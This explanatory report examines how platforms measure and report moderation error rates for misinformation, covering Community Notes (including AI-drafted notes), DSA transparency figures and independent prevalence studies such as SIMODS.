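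Other categories moved less, or for different reasons. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of adult nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% between the end of 2025 and mid-2026, after Meta used large language models to find violations it had been missing. A better model can reduce both wrongful and missed interventions, so the 2026 gains may owe as much to new technology as to the thresholds. Meta also said in March 2026 its next reports would reflect the use of AI to measure prevalence, which makes comparisons with earlier figures less reliable.

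Readers can learn almost nothing about misinformation from these figures. Meta still removes false claims that are likely to contribute to imminent physical harm or to interfere with elections, and the precision sample may include such removals. But most of the posts that American fact-checkers rated were labelled and shown to fewer people, and were never candidates for removal. When Meta ended the programme, it withdrew the rule for labelling those posts, so a false post that now goes unlabelled isn't a false negative. Meta's precision could rise to 100% even if American users saw more false claims than before.

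### How community notes decide what to show

Twitter began testing community notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes on posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0. An algorithm then looks for the numbers that best explain all the ratings:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

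The rater term is higher for people who rate most notes generously. The algorithm infers viewpoints only from which raters agreed in the past. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the resulting scores on X closely follow politics, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above. The note term is the approval that remains after accounting for generosity and shared viewpoints. X displays a note when this term passes a cut-off. Its documentation has long given 0.40 as the standard value, though the code varies it in some cases.

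In the following invented example, the overall mean is 0.5 and all raters are equally generous. Half the raters have a viewpoint of −1 (left) and half have +1 (right).

| Note | Left's rating | Right's rating | Average | Note term | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | No |
| B | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.30 | No |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 | Yes |

Note B fails despite an average of 0.80 because part of its support comes from one side's preference. Recruiting more supporters from that side doesn't help. If 90 of note A's 100 raters were left-leaning, 90% of the raters would call it helpful, but its note term would still be zero because viewpoint explains the whole difference.

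The algorithm also pulls every note term towards zero, so a note with few ratings can't score high enough to appear. Suppose the pull has the weight of five ratings. A note that deserves a term of 0.48 would score 0.24 after five ratings, which is too low to appear, and 0.44 after fifty, which is high enough. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the system for X's owner, say in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note on X needs about ten ratings in practice.

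Notes don't enforce a rule, so precision and recall apply to them only loosely. Precision is the share of displayed notes that are accurate, and recall is the share of misleading posts that get a displayed note. The design strongly favours precision, because X doesn't display a note if raters disagree about it or too few people rate it. A careless note accusing the doctor of spreading the vaccine myth would probably not be displayed, since raters on both sides could watch the rest of the video and see the mistake. But an accurate note on the other user's video could also go undisplayed if opinions about vaccines divide the raters.

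### What notes get right and what they miss

The evidence on accuracy is good for one subject, Covid vaccines. Allen and colleagues found 97% of the vaccine notes they examined entirely accurate, as Miller and colleagues recount. Health agencies publish a lot about vaccines, so notes on breaking news may be less accurate. People who disagree about most things can still share a false belief, so their agreement on a note doesn't guarantee that it is true.

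X displayed 10.0% of the 437,396 Community Notes written between November 2022 and July 2024, but 30.2% of those displayed later disappeared as more ratings came in, according to *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026). That left 7% of all the notes on display. Some of the notes that disappeared may have been wrong, and removing those would have improved precision.

Notes in smaller languages are less likely to be rated helpful. *Community Notes* (2025), a comparison across languages, found that raters judged an average of 10.9% of notes helpful in languages with more than 1,000 notes, but 5.83% in Polish. Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had no notes rated helpful.

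The low display rate keeps accurate notes from users, as well as bad ones. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) cites a study of misleading posts on X for which someone had proposed an accurate note. Users never saw that note on 74% of the posts. Recall was therefore 26% among those posts, and it must be lower among all misleading posts, because many attract no proposal. The 26% figure is below the 32% at which FALSE stamps broke even in Pennycook and colleagues' experiment, although notes are probably too rare to have the same effect.

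Notes also arrive late. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that Chuai and colleagues found a median delay of 18.1 hours between a post and its note, while half of a post's reposts happen within 6.25 hours on average. If the number of reposts still to come kept halving every 6.25 hours, about 87% of reposts would come before the note.

Because of the delay, notes may reduce total reposts by much less than studies of their effects suggest. One study that Miller and colleagues cite found that reposts fell by 46% once a note was attached, and another found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62%. If both figures describe what happens after the note appears, they apply to only the last 13% of reposts, and a typical note prevents 6% to 8% of the total. This rough estimate is too low if posts that attract notes keep spreading for longer than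 others. In the second study, notes also roughly doubled the odds that an author deleted a misleading post.

Speed matters most in an emergency. During the riots that followed the 2024 Southport attack in England, five high-profile accounts that had pushed false information published 1,060 posts, and only one post received a note. The accounts drew more than 430 million views, though not all of the posts were necessarily false. A system that takes most of a day would be too slow to help people living below a burst dam.

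### Notes written by AI

X has tried to get more notes proposed without lowering the standard for displaying them. Since September 2025 it has let outside developers run AI systems that propose notes, while human volunteers still decide which ones appear. A year later, X was displaying 86% more notes each day.

Most of the AI notes come from X's own Community Writer. It starts with posts on which users have requested a note or asked X's chatbot, Grok, whether a claim is true. One model predicts which posts could earn a helpful note. Two versions of Grok then research the post and draft notes, and other models reject drafts that raters would probably dislike. For a video, one of these models compares screenshots taken at intervals from the video with screenshots of the sources, so it can miss a brief caption, as the detection systems do. Once a note is out, software checks its ratings every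 minute and withdraws the note if it seems likely to fail.

Only a small fraction of posts end up with a displayed note. In June 2026 the largest feed contained 682,889 posts. The Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 of them, and X displayed notes on 946. Across all feeds, the Community Writer produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, using 22% of volunteers' ratings.

Among posts with a displayed note, 42% had no note proposed by a human. Miller and colleagues infer that volunteers found the AI note good enough. Some of these posts might still have received a note without the AI, since a volunteer who sees a good note has little reason to write another.

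Over three months, outside researchers Li and Bakker published 1,614 notes on X written by a different AI writer and compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI notes on average, though the advantage was smaller among raters on the right, and smaller for videos than for text. But X displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones.

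Timing probably explains much of the gap. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 against 51 for human notes. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, AI notes scored higher than human notes (0.21 against 0.18), so good notes were evidently failing for lack of ratings.

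Both evaluations measured what raters thought of the notes, and the Community Writer also learns from past ratings. It is therefore good at writing notes that people accept, but acceptance is only indirect evidence that a note is true. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. In this system, Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to volunteers' ratings and suggestions.

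Volunteers' time is now the main limit, and reusing notes saves some of it. X already copies notes to other posts that contain the same image or video. Arora and colleagues tested whether notes from X could also be attached to posts on another network, Bluesky, that made the same claim in different words. They found 140 of 340 claims on Bluesky, and nearly half of the matching posts appeared after a helpful note existed, so those posts could have carried a note from the start. But the matching system had a precision of 72.6%, so more than a quarter of the notes it attached didn't fit the post. It found 70.1% of known matches. Reuse therefore loses some of the precision that the rating process was designed to protect. The test also left out claims that depended on images or video, which are likely to be harder to match.

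### Notes on Meta and TikTok

Meta began testing notes in the United States in early 2025, using X's published algorithm. It soon extended them to Reels, its short-video format. In September 2025, Meta reported that about 6% of proposed notes had appeared. Meta does not let AI systems submit notes, but people may use AI to help write them.

Unlike a fact-checker's rating, a note on Meta's platforms doesn't reduce a post's reach or income, or give its author a strike. A wrong note therefore harms a creator less than a wrong rating does, but the creator can't appeal it. A correct note also does less to slow the spread of a false video, because the recommendation system keeps promoting it.

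TikTok introduced its own version, Footnotes, in the United States in 2025 to supplement fact-checking. In Europe, both companies kept their fact-checking partners. Meta renewed its contracts with fact-checkers outside the United States for 2026, but with less funding, according to media reports cited by the Oversight Board.

### The Oversight Board's opinion

Meta asked the Board which countries it should leave out when it extended notes beyond the United States. It did not ask whether notes worked better than fact-checking, and the Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion. The Board gave more weight to the risk that notes would themselves do harm than to the risk that they would fail to stop harmful falsehoods.

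The harm can follow from the algorithm, which measures agreement across a single line of division, whichever one best explains the ratings. An expert told the Board that in some countries that line could be loyalty to a football star instead of politics. If two large groups disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a minority, a false note about that minority would win approval from both sides and appear. It would look like note C in the example above. The design can therefore produce wrong notes as well as missing ones, particularly where the minority has few volunteers.

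Organised groups could also exploit the system. The Board cites research in which dishonest raters could suppress chosen notes if they made up 5% to 20% of all raters. On Meta, a displayed note stays open to further ratings for two weeks, which gives such a group time to vote it down. Meta told the Board that it had so far detected no coordinated manipulation.

The Board advised Meta to keep notes out of countries in crisis or prolonged conflict, and those with persistent obstacles to internet access. It said Meta should initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and should not introduce notes in repressive countries with weak civil societies until it can show that it protects volunteers' identities. The Board also recommended delay where Meta can't support the local languages, and caution before elections and in societies with several overlapping divisions.

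It criticised one practice that probably lowers recall. When Meta's software flags a post as a possible violation of the Community Standards, Meta shows it less often to the volunteers who write notes until the post is reviewed, so the posts that most need context may be the least likely to get it.

The Board also saw a good case for notes. They leave speech online and explain what is wrong with it, and some research finds that people trust them more than plain warning labels. Notes can cover opinions and politicians' posts, both of which Meta exempted from fact-checking. They might also reach languages and subjects that have few professional fact-checkers. Notes should be compared with fact-checking as it worked in practice, and the Board had earlier found that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of posts in their queues.

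These are stronger arguments for adding notes than for replacing fact-checkers with them. Notes often rely on fact-checkers' work, and one study the Board cites ranked fact-checking organisations as the third most used source worldwide. If Meta's spending cuts force some of them to close, volunteers will have less to cite. A platform that uses both can have fact-checkers handle urgent claims and leave others to notes, which take longer.

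The Board based most of its analysis on X because Meta had given it only a few summary figures, in confidence. Meta has said it plans to publish data comparable to X's, including the text of notes and the ratings they received. Researchers could then check the accuracy of a sample of displayed notes.

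## What platforms report about their own error rates

Meta chose which error figures to publish when it changed its policy, but in the EU, the DSA requires large platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, broken down by official EU language.

The Digital Services Act doesn't define accuracy. In a 2025 company announcement, *Digital Services Act*, TikTok reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half of 2025 without saying what it was a percentage of. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* had already argued that the term should mean precision and recall, because the law has to balance freedom of expression against the right to non-discrimination.

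### What the template asks for

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common reporting template, which platforms have had to use since 1 July 2025. The template has fields for accuracy, precision and recall, with separate rows for each moderation system, such as each classifier. The largest platforms report every six months.

In the language figures, each video counts under the language of the part that breaks the rule. A video with German speech and English subtitles counts as English if only the subtitles break the rule. If only the pictures break the rule, the video counts towards no language, so the breakdown leaves out misleading footage without words.

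The template contains no formulas, and its wording is confusing. Platforms are asked to report the three figures "for automatically removed content", but recall in a sample of removed content is always 100%, because the sample contains no violations that the system missed. To get a meaningful figure, a platform has to add content that the system did not remove, and the template does not specify which content to add. The platform must describe its method in a text field.

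Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, point out in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that the rules still allow platforms to calculate accuracy in very different ways. A platform can recheck a random sample of its decisions, or it can count every decision that nobody successfully appealed as correct. Suppose it removes 1,000 videos, 200 of them wrongly, and reverses 40 removals on appeal. Its accuracy would be about 80% based on a good random sample, but 96% based on appeals. If it had granted only 10 appeals, the second figure would be 99%, even though the same 200 removals were wrong.

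### The first figures under the template

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collected the figures that eight platforms reported for July to December 2025. The table's last column, which is not from the study, follows from the other three if they describe a single sample.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations in the sample |
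|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | at most 1% |
| Instagram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | at most 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | impossible |
| TikTok | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | about 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.998 | 0.9865 | about 75% |
| YouTube | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | about 1.1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 0.977 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | about 59% |

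The calculation starts from the errors. For each violation in a sample, there are on average (1 − recall) misses and recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrongful interventions. All the errors together make up 1 − accuracy of the sample, so:

share of violations = (1 − accuracy) ÷ (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision)

The results range from about 1% to 96%, so the platforms evidently measured very different things. X's recall of 0.99 and Facebook's of 0.52 don't show that X finds a larger share of the violations on its service than Facebook does.

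Facebook's systems missed 48% of the violations but still had an accuracy of 1.00, presumably after rounding. Facebook's and Instagram's precision is higher here than in Meta's own global figures, which cover most enforcement actions, not just automated removals.

### What YouTube and TikTok seem to have measured

YouTube's figures imply that a sample of a million items would contain about 10,800 violations. The automated systems would catch 16 of them and wrongly act on 3 other items. A system that never acted would have the same accuracy, 98.92%. Trujillo and colleagues note that YouTube reported ranges instead of single values, so the table probably shows averages. This hardly affects the result, because when recall is close to zero, nearly every error is a miss and the share of violations is almost exactly 1 − accuracy.

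A recall of 0.15% may mainly show how rarely YouTube's software removes videos without a person, since it normally sends suspect videos to human reviewers. The figure would be this low if YouTube counted only the videos that software removed alone and compared them with all violations, which fits the template's phrase "automatically removed content". It would then leave out what the software and the reviewers catch together, so it doesn't necessarily mean that YouTube leaves 99.85% of violations online.

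TikTok's figures imply a very different sample. Out of 1,000 items, about 964 would be violations:

| | System acts | System leaves alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 904 | 60 | 964 |
| Innocent items | 22 | 14 | 36 |
| Total | 926 | 74 | 1,000 |

Allowing for rounding, violations make up between about 95% and 98% of the sample. A system that acted against every item would be about 96% accurate, higher than TikTok's 91.8%. The system in the table acted against 22 of the 36 items that broke no rules, although rounding makes that proportion very uncertain.

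This can't be a random sample of uploads, because TikTok removed about 0.5% of the videos uploaded worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The sample more likely consists of items that TikTok's systems had flagged or users had reported. The recall of 93.8% would then leave out any violation that nobody had noticed. If 1,000 violations went unnoticed for every 964 in the sample, recall would be 46%.

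TikTok's public description fits this reading. TikTok said later checks had confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions, according to Global Dating Insights. The coverage called this accuracy, but it is the precision figure from the table. It covers only the actions TikTok took, so it doesn't show how many violations TikTok missed.

The fall from 99.2% in TikTok's previous report to 91.8% under the template may therefore reflect only a change of definition. If the 99.2% measured precision, it should be compared with 97.6%, and the share of wrongful actions tripled from 0.8% to 2.4%. But even that comparison is doubtful, because TikTok also began counting comments and other content in its removals.

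Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures cannot all describe one sample. Given the first two, accuracy could not be lower than about 0.89, but Snapchat reported 0.84. It may have averaged the results of several systems, or used different samples for different indicators. Snap's *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) replaced the original report about five weeks after the original was published. The Regulation allows such updates, so anyone who cites a platform's figures needs to note the version.

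### Countries instead of languages

Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages, and X for seven. TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube gave figures by country. Snapchat explained that it generally doesn't track the language of content. Pinterest gave figures by neither language nor country. Trujillo and colleagues describe LinkedIn inconsistently, in one place as covering 22 languages and in another as reporting by country.

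A country's overall figures can look good even when the system works badly in one language. Belgium has three official languages, and a Hungarian-language video posted in Romania counts towards Romania's figures. Suppose that 95% of a country's removals are of videos in the main language and 98% of those are correct, while the other 5% are of videos in a minority language and only 60% of those are correct. The national precision would still be about 96%. Wrongful removals caused by a speech recogniser that keeps dropping the word "not" in the minority language would hardly affect that figure.

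### Reports that don't match the public database

The totals in the public database of statements of reasons should match those in the platforms' reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules.

| July to December 2025 | Actions in the platform's report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
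| Facebook | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
| Instagram | 55.9 million | 53.1 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 30.0 million | 0.2 million |
| X | 20.9 million | none |
| Snapchat | 19.8 million | 0.7 million |

The two sources also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked none of their statements of reasons as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, even though they covered content restricted on the day it was posted. The researchers think different teams within a company may prepare the reports and the database entries.

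Some platforms filed their statements late. TikTok's median delay between a decision and its statement was 17.6 days, and it submitted nothing on 36 days. X's median delay was 30.9 days, while YouTube usually took one day. Delay probably doesn't explain the gap in TikTok's totals, because more than a third of the actions are missing and 18 days is only about a tenth of the half-year. Late statements from the previous half-year would also have offset some of those missing at the end of this one.

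These problems are not new. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) had already checked the database against platforms' reports for discrepancies. The common template makes such comparisons easier because software can now read the reports, but the numbers still do not agree. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission and platforms discussed the quality of the data and the inconsistencies, according to the Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act*.

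The mismatch makes it hard to work out how many people a platform has wronged. The estimate requires multiplying an error rate by the number of decisions, and TikTok's report contains 53% more decisions than the database does.

### How a combined rate hides errors about factual claims

Even a perfectly measured overall error rate would show little about errors in misinformation removals, because these are a small share of all removals. TikTok removed 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and 93.8% of its removals, or about 105 million, were automated. Over the same months it removed 218,163 videos under its misinformation policy. If all of those removals had been automated and wrong, correcting every one would have raised TikTok's precision only from 97.6% to 97.8%.

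The true effect is probably smaller still, because TikTok sends most suspected misinformation to moderators. The template's indicators cover automated removals, so they may include very few judgements about factual claims. They also leave out labels and limits on reach.

Some evidence suggests that errors are much more common for misinformation than overall. Under TikTok's misinformation policy, reversals on appeal equalled 21% of removals, whereas the platform's overall precision implies that 2.4% of automated removals were wrong. The gap is large, but the comparison is rough because some of the appeals may concern earlier removals and people made many of the decisions.

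A combined rate can improve while the rate for every category gets worse. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 spam comments with 99% precision and 1,000 false videos with 80% precision, for a combined precision of 89.5%. Six months later it removes 19,000 spam comments with 98% precision and 1,000 false videos with 70% precision. Combined precision rises to 96.6% because spam comments, which are easier to judge, now make up 95% of removals.

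Recall has the same weakness. If misinformation made up 5% of the violations in Facebook's sample, Facebook could have reached its 52% recall by catching 55% of the other violations and no misinformation.

The Commission's template has a category for misinformation and disinformation, but only for counting measures such as removals and labels. It does not include accuracy figures by category. A classifier that handles only misinformation should get its own row, but a platform that uses one large model to apply many rules could report a single set of figures for all of them.

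### Disclosures that would reveal the error rate

For misinformation alone, a platform would need to publish:

- the number of labels, limits on reach and removals, and how many of each a person confirmed
- the precision of each action, from a random sample that reviewers recheck without knowing the original decision
- recall, from a sample that includes videos nobody had flagged or reported
- the number of items in each sample, how the platform chose them and what share were violations
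- the same figures by language, with margins of error
- the share of videos on which reviewers could not agree
- the number of decisions from the same period that the platform later reversed, and the number of violations it first left up and then removed after a report

The last item would let outsiders test the other figures. Agarwal and colleagues show that the number of successful appeals sets a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, regardless of who appeals. Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million videos. If it reverses 47,000 of those removals, it has conceded that 4.7% were wrong. It could have kept its promise only if more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified, for instance because it restored videos out of goodwill.

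User reports set a maximum for recall in a similar way. If a platform's systems remove a million violations and the platform removes another 140,000 only after users report them, the systems' recall cannot be higher than 87.7%. It may be much lower, because users don't report every violation. Both tests can show that a platform missed its target, but not that it met it.

Error rates can be compared directly only if they cover the same decisions. TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, equal to 4.8% of removals. That is twice the error rate implied by its EU precision, but it doesn't disprove the EU figure, because the reinstatements cover other countries, include videos removed by people, and may include some removed before October.

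The tests also need a target that the platform set in advance, and the DSA doesn't require one. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish targets separately for each policy area, language and type of enforcement. They acknowledge that a platform might choose a target so lax that it could never miss it, so they would make it publish the target it uses internally and explain any change. They also concede that separate targets would add a lot of reporting, and they propose setting them only for areas with enough decisions to make the test informative.

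That limit would exclude many smaller languages, where reporting is already weakest. A simple alternative for measuring precision is to recheck every removal, which a platform could do if it had removed only 200 videos in Maltese.

Recall is harder to measure. If one video in a thousand breaks the misinformation rule, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten violations. If the system caught six of them, its true recall could be from about 26% to 88%. The platform can get a better estimate from the same number of checks by sampling more heavily among videos its system scores as suspicious, then weighting the results to represent all uploads. It would still have to check some low-scoring videos, because those include the false claims the system misses.

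## Checking the figures from outside

Platforms draw and label the samples behind the precision and recall figures in their DSA reports. To check both figures, an outsider would need one sample of removed videos and another of all uploads. But the public can no longer see removed videos, and few platforms provide random samples of the rest. Most outside studies therefore measure how much false content people see, rather than how accurately platforms identify it.

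### Two errors, two samples

To estimate precision, a researcher draws removed videos at random and counts how many broke the rule. To estimate recall, the researcher draws at random from all uploads, finds the violations and counts how many the platform had acted on.

The number of videos needed depends on the expected share *s* and the acceptable margin of error *m*. For 95% confidence:

sample size = 1.96² × *s* × (1 − *s*) ÷ *m*²

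Estimating a precision near 90% to within 2 percentage points takes about 865 removed videos. Estimating a recall near 50% to within 5 points takes about 385 violating videos, but the researcher has to find them first. If 1% of uploads break the rule, finding them means checking about 38,500 uploads. At a minute per video, one person could check the removed videos in two working days and the uploads in about four months.

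The sample probably has to be larger for misinformation alone. In an older report, TikTok said it removed about 1% of videos under all its rules combined, and only some of those were removed for misinformation. If one upload in a thousand breaks the misinformation rule, the researcher needs a sample of about 385,000 uploads.

Labellers' mistakes can also badly distort an estimate of recall. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 uploads are violations and the platform acted on 80 of them, so its true recall is 80%. The labellers recognise 90 of the violations but also wrongly label 2% of the innocent videos, or 198, as violations, which gives 288 supposed violations. The platform acted on about 72 of the 90 real ones and, if it wrongly acts on 1% of innocent videos, on about two of the 198 mislabelled ones. Its recall therefore appears to be 26%. Checking those 288 videos a second time would remove most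 of this error with little extra work.

### Sampling by score and by views

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* recommends reducing the work through stratified sampling, which means checking a larger share of the videos a classifier scores as suspicious and then weighting the results.

Suppose a platform left 100,000 videos online, of which 90,000 have low scores and 10,000 have high ones. A researcher checks 1,000 from each group and finds one violation among the low scores and 80 among the high ones. Scaling each rate to the size of its group gives an estimate of about 90 missed violations among the low scores and 800 among the high ones, or 890 in total. Without this weighting, the 81 violations in 2,000 checks would give an estimate of 4,050.

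A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, because people still decide what counts as a violation. The estimate is still sensitive to small changes in the low-scoring group, where finding two violations instead of one would add another 90 to the total.

The paper tested the method on 1.7 million comments from news sites, about 100,000 of them toxic. A filter based on ten keywords was about 95% accurate but caught only 33% of the toxic comments. The best versions of stratified sampling needed up to half as many labels as random sampling to measure what the filter had missed.

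Another method gives each video a chance of selection in proportion to its views, so the sample represents what people watched instead of what people posted. TikTok for Science's *Did TikTok fuel the violence of autumn 2026 in France?* (2026) analysed 964,000 videos about that autumn's protests. Accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers posted 87% of the videos but drew 48% of the views, while media outlets posted 1.6% and drew 19%. A view-weighted sample would therefore contain about twelve times as many media videos as a plain random sample of the same size.

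Weighting a sample by views suits a study of harm to viewers. It is less suitable for studying wrongful removals, because it would rarely select videos from creators with small audiences and could never select a video that the platform removed before anyone watched it.

### The SIMODS measurement

SIMODS, the largest recent outside measurement in Europe, weighted its results by views. The project, led by Science Feedback with fact-checking organisations and researchers in Spain, covered six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Science Feedback's *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026) reports the results for October 2025.

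The team searched for about 100 keywords in each language, covering the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "migrants", and half were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". The searches and LinkedIn's own sample produced about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views. A language model filtered out irrelevant posts from a random subset, and the team drew a view-weighted sample of about 500 relevant posts per platform and country.

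Professional fact-checkers labelled each post. One label covered false or misleading claims that could cause public harm. Others covered credible information, unverifiable material such as opinions, and borderline posts that fed a misleading narrative without stating a falsehood. The team calculated prevalence as:

false or misleading ÷ (false or misleading + credible + unverifiable)

| Platform | Prevalence | 95% interval |
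|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 25.0% | 22.6–27.5% |
| Facebook | 14.9% | 13.2–16.8% |
| YouTube | 12.3% | 10.6–13.9% |
| X | 10.6% | 9.0–12.2% |
| Instagram | 7.7% | 6.5–9.2% |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% | 0.5–1.5% |

About a quarter of the TikTok posts on these topics, weighted by views, contained false or misleading claims. Including borderline posts raises the share to 40.5%, so the estimate depends heavily on the definition used.

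A second fact-checker independently reviewed a fifth of the posts and agreed with the first on 85% of them. Many of the disagreements were over whether a post was credible or unverifiable, which doesn't affect prevalence because the formula counts both as legitimate content. The published intervals account for the remaining disagreements and the sample size.

They don't allow for the choice of keywords, which matters more. Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the first SIMODS measurement, from spring 2025, in *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*. They measured how often a junior fact-checker's label changed after review with a senior colleague, then simulated similar changes to the labels of posts that only the junior had seen. This raised YouTube's estimated prevalence from 6.8% to 8.3% and TikTok's from 20.1% to 20.8%.

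They then recalculated the results many times, each time with a randomly redrawn set of keywords. With both sources of uncertainty included, TikTok's interval widened from 17.9–22.6% to 14.8–26.9%. The October interval would probably widen by a similar amount, but its lower end would still be far above zero.

The reported rise on TikTok, from about 20% in spring to 25% in October, may come partly from the new way of collecting posts. Science Feedback found clear increases only on TikTok and YouTube, the two platforms that had given the team access to their research interfaces for the second round.

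SIMODS also checked for labels on AI-generated images and videos. Only 16.5% of the misinformation that contained them had a visible label from the platform or the creator. This figure doesn't measure the recall of any single labelling rule, because the platforms' rules differ. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content and shows the label on the video, while X has no general labelling requirement. A missing label on X may therefore break no rule, although it leaves viewers equally uninformed.

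### One post in four, or one view in ten thousand

In its March 2026 report under the EU Code, TikTok stated that fewer than 1 in 10,000 views in the EEA during the first half of 2025 were of content it had "identified and removed" as harmful misinformation. SIMODS found about 2,500 per 10,000. Both figures can be right, because TikTok's covers only content it identified and removed.

One reason is that TikTok counts views of everything, including dance and cooking videos, while SIMODS counted only posts on five topics where misinformation is common. The other is that TikTok's figure includes only misinformation the company found and removed. SIMODS counted false content still online when the team collected it, whether or not TikTok had noticed it.

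Suppose TikTok videos get a million views, 20,000 of them on the SIMODS topics. A quarter of those, or 5,000, go to false videos. TikTok later finds and removes some of these videos, which account for 90 views. It can then report that fewer than 1 in 10,000 views went to false videos it removed, although false videos on these topics received 50 in every 10,000.

A platform that removed nothing would score zero on TikTok's measure. The figure also falls when a platform removes videos sooner, so readers can't tell from a low figure alone whether the platform is removing videos faster or missing more of them.

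The SIMODS figure isn't a count of false negatives either, because the fact-checkers used one definition for all six platforms instead of each platform's own rules. TikTok may also have limited the reach of some of the videos already.

A smaller test came closer to counting misses because it judged videos against the platforms' own policies. In Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation* (October 2026), an AI model flagged likely violations among French and Spanish videos. Fact-checkers reviewed the most-viewed of these and confirmed 87 on TikTok and 82 on YouTube. The investigators reported the confirmed videos, then another 168 from known repeat offenders.

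TikTok restricted a small minority of the reported videos, mostly by limiting their reach under its rule on conspiracy theories. It changed none of its decisions after 147 appeals. YouTube answered none of the reports. Its climate rule only bars advertising on violating videos, and fewer than 5% of those videos appeared to have lost their ads after 72 hours.

The test is good evidence that reporting a violation often doesn't work. It can't measure recall, because the investigators searched only videos that were still online. A platform that had already removed 99% of its climate misinformation would still have some left for them to find.

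### What the auditors checked

Auditors can see material that outside researchers can't, including removed videos. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the second round of yearly DSA audits, which covered 21 platforms and two search engines.

The auditors gave a separate opinion on each legal duty. Of these opinions, 79% were positive, 15% were positive with comments and 6% were negative, down from 11% a year earlier. Even so, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion.

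The auditors' overall opinions are a poor way to compare platforms. X received no negative opinion on any duty, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open Commission investigations. For the same reason, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

Content moderation duties received the most negative opinions, and the handling of users' complaints was among the weakest areas. Platforms did worst on their duty to tell people who report content, without delay, what was decided and how to contest it. This duty received a negative opinion in 43% of the audit reports.

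Auditors found no platform in breach of the duty to apply its restrictions diligently, objectively and proportionately, but they based this conclusion mostly on the platforms' processes and controls. An auditor can test a control by confirming, for example, that staff recheck a sample of removals each week. Such a test can confirm that a platform looks for mistakes, but not how many it makes.

To estimate the error rate, the auditor would have to recheck decisions directly. KPMG found that auditors used both approaches but didn't always disclose which one they had applied to which duty. Sample size also matters. If an auditor rechecked 60 removals and found no mistakes, almost 5% of all removals could still be wrong.

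The DSA also sets no maximum error rate, so an auditor could confirm that YouTube correctly calculated its reported recall of 0.15% but would have no legal standard for calling it too low.

### Researchers' access to data

Researchers could make these checks themselves if platforms gave them the data. The DSA gives qualifying researchers a right to public data, such as posts and view counts, to study the risks that large platforms create. Researchers who pass a stricter vetting process can also request non-public data.

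The SIMODS team asked all six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 public posts per language, and only LinkedIn provided one. TikTok and YouTube gave access to research interfaces that allow searches by keyword or date but don't supply random samples. On Instagram, the team could download posts only from verified accounts and those with at least 25,000 followers. X refused the request in January 2025, saying the project didn't meet the legal requirements, and hadn't answered an appeal by February 2026.

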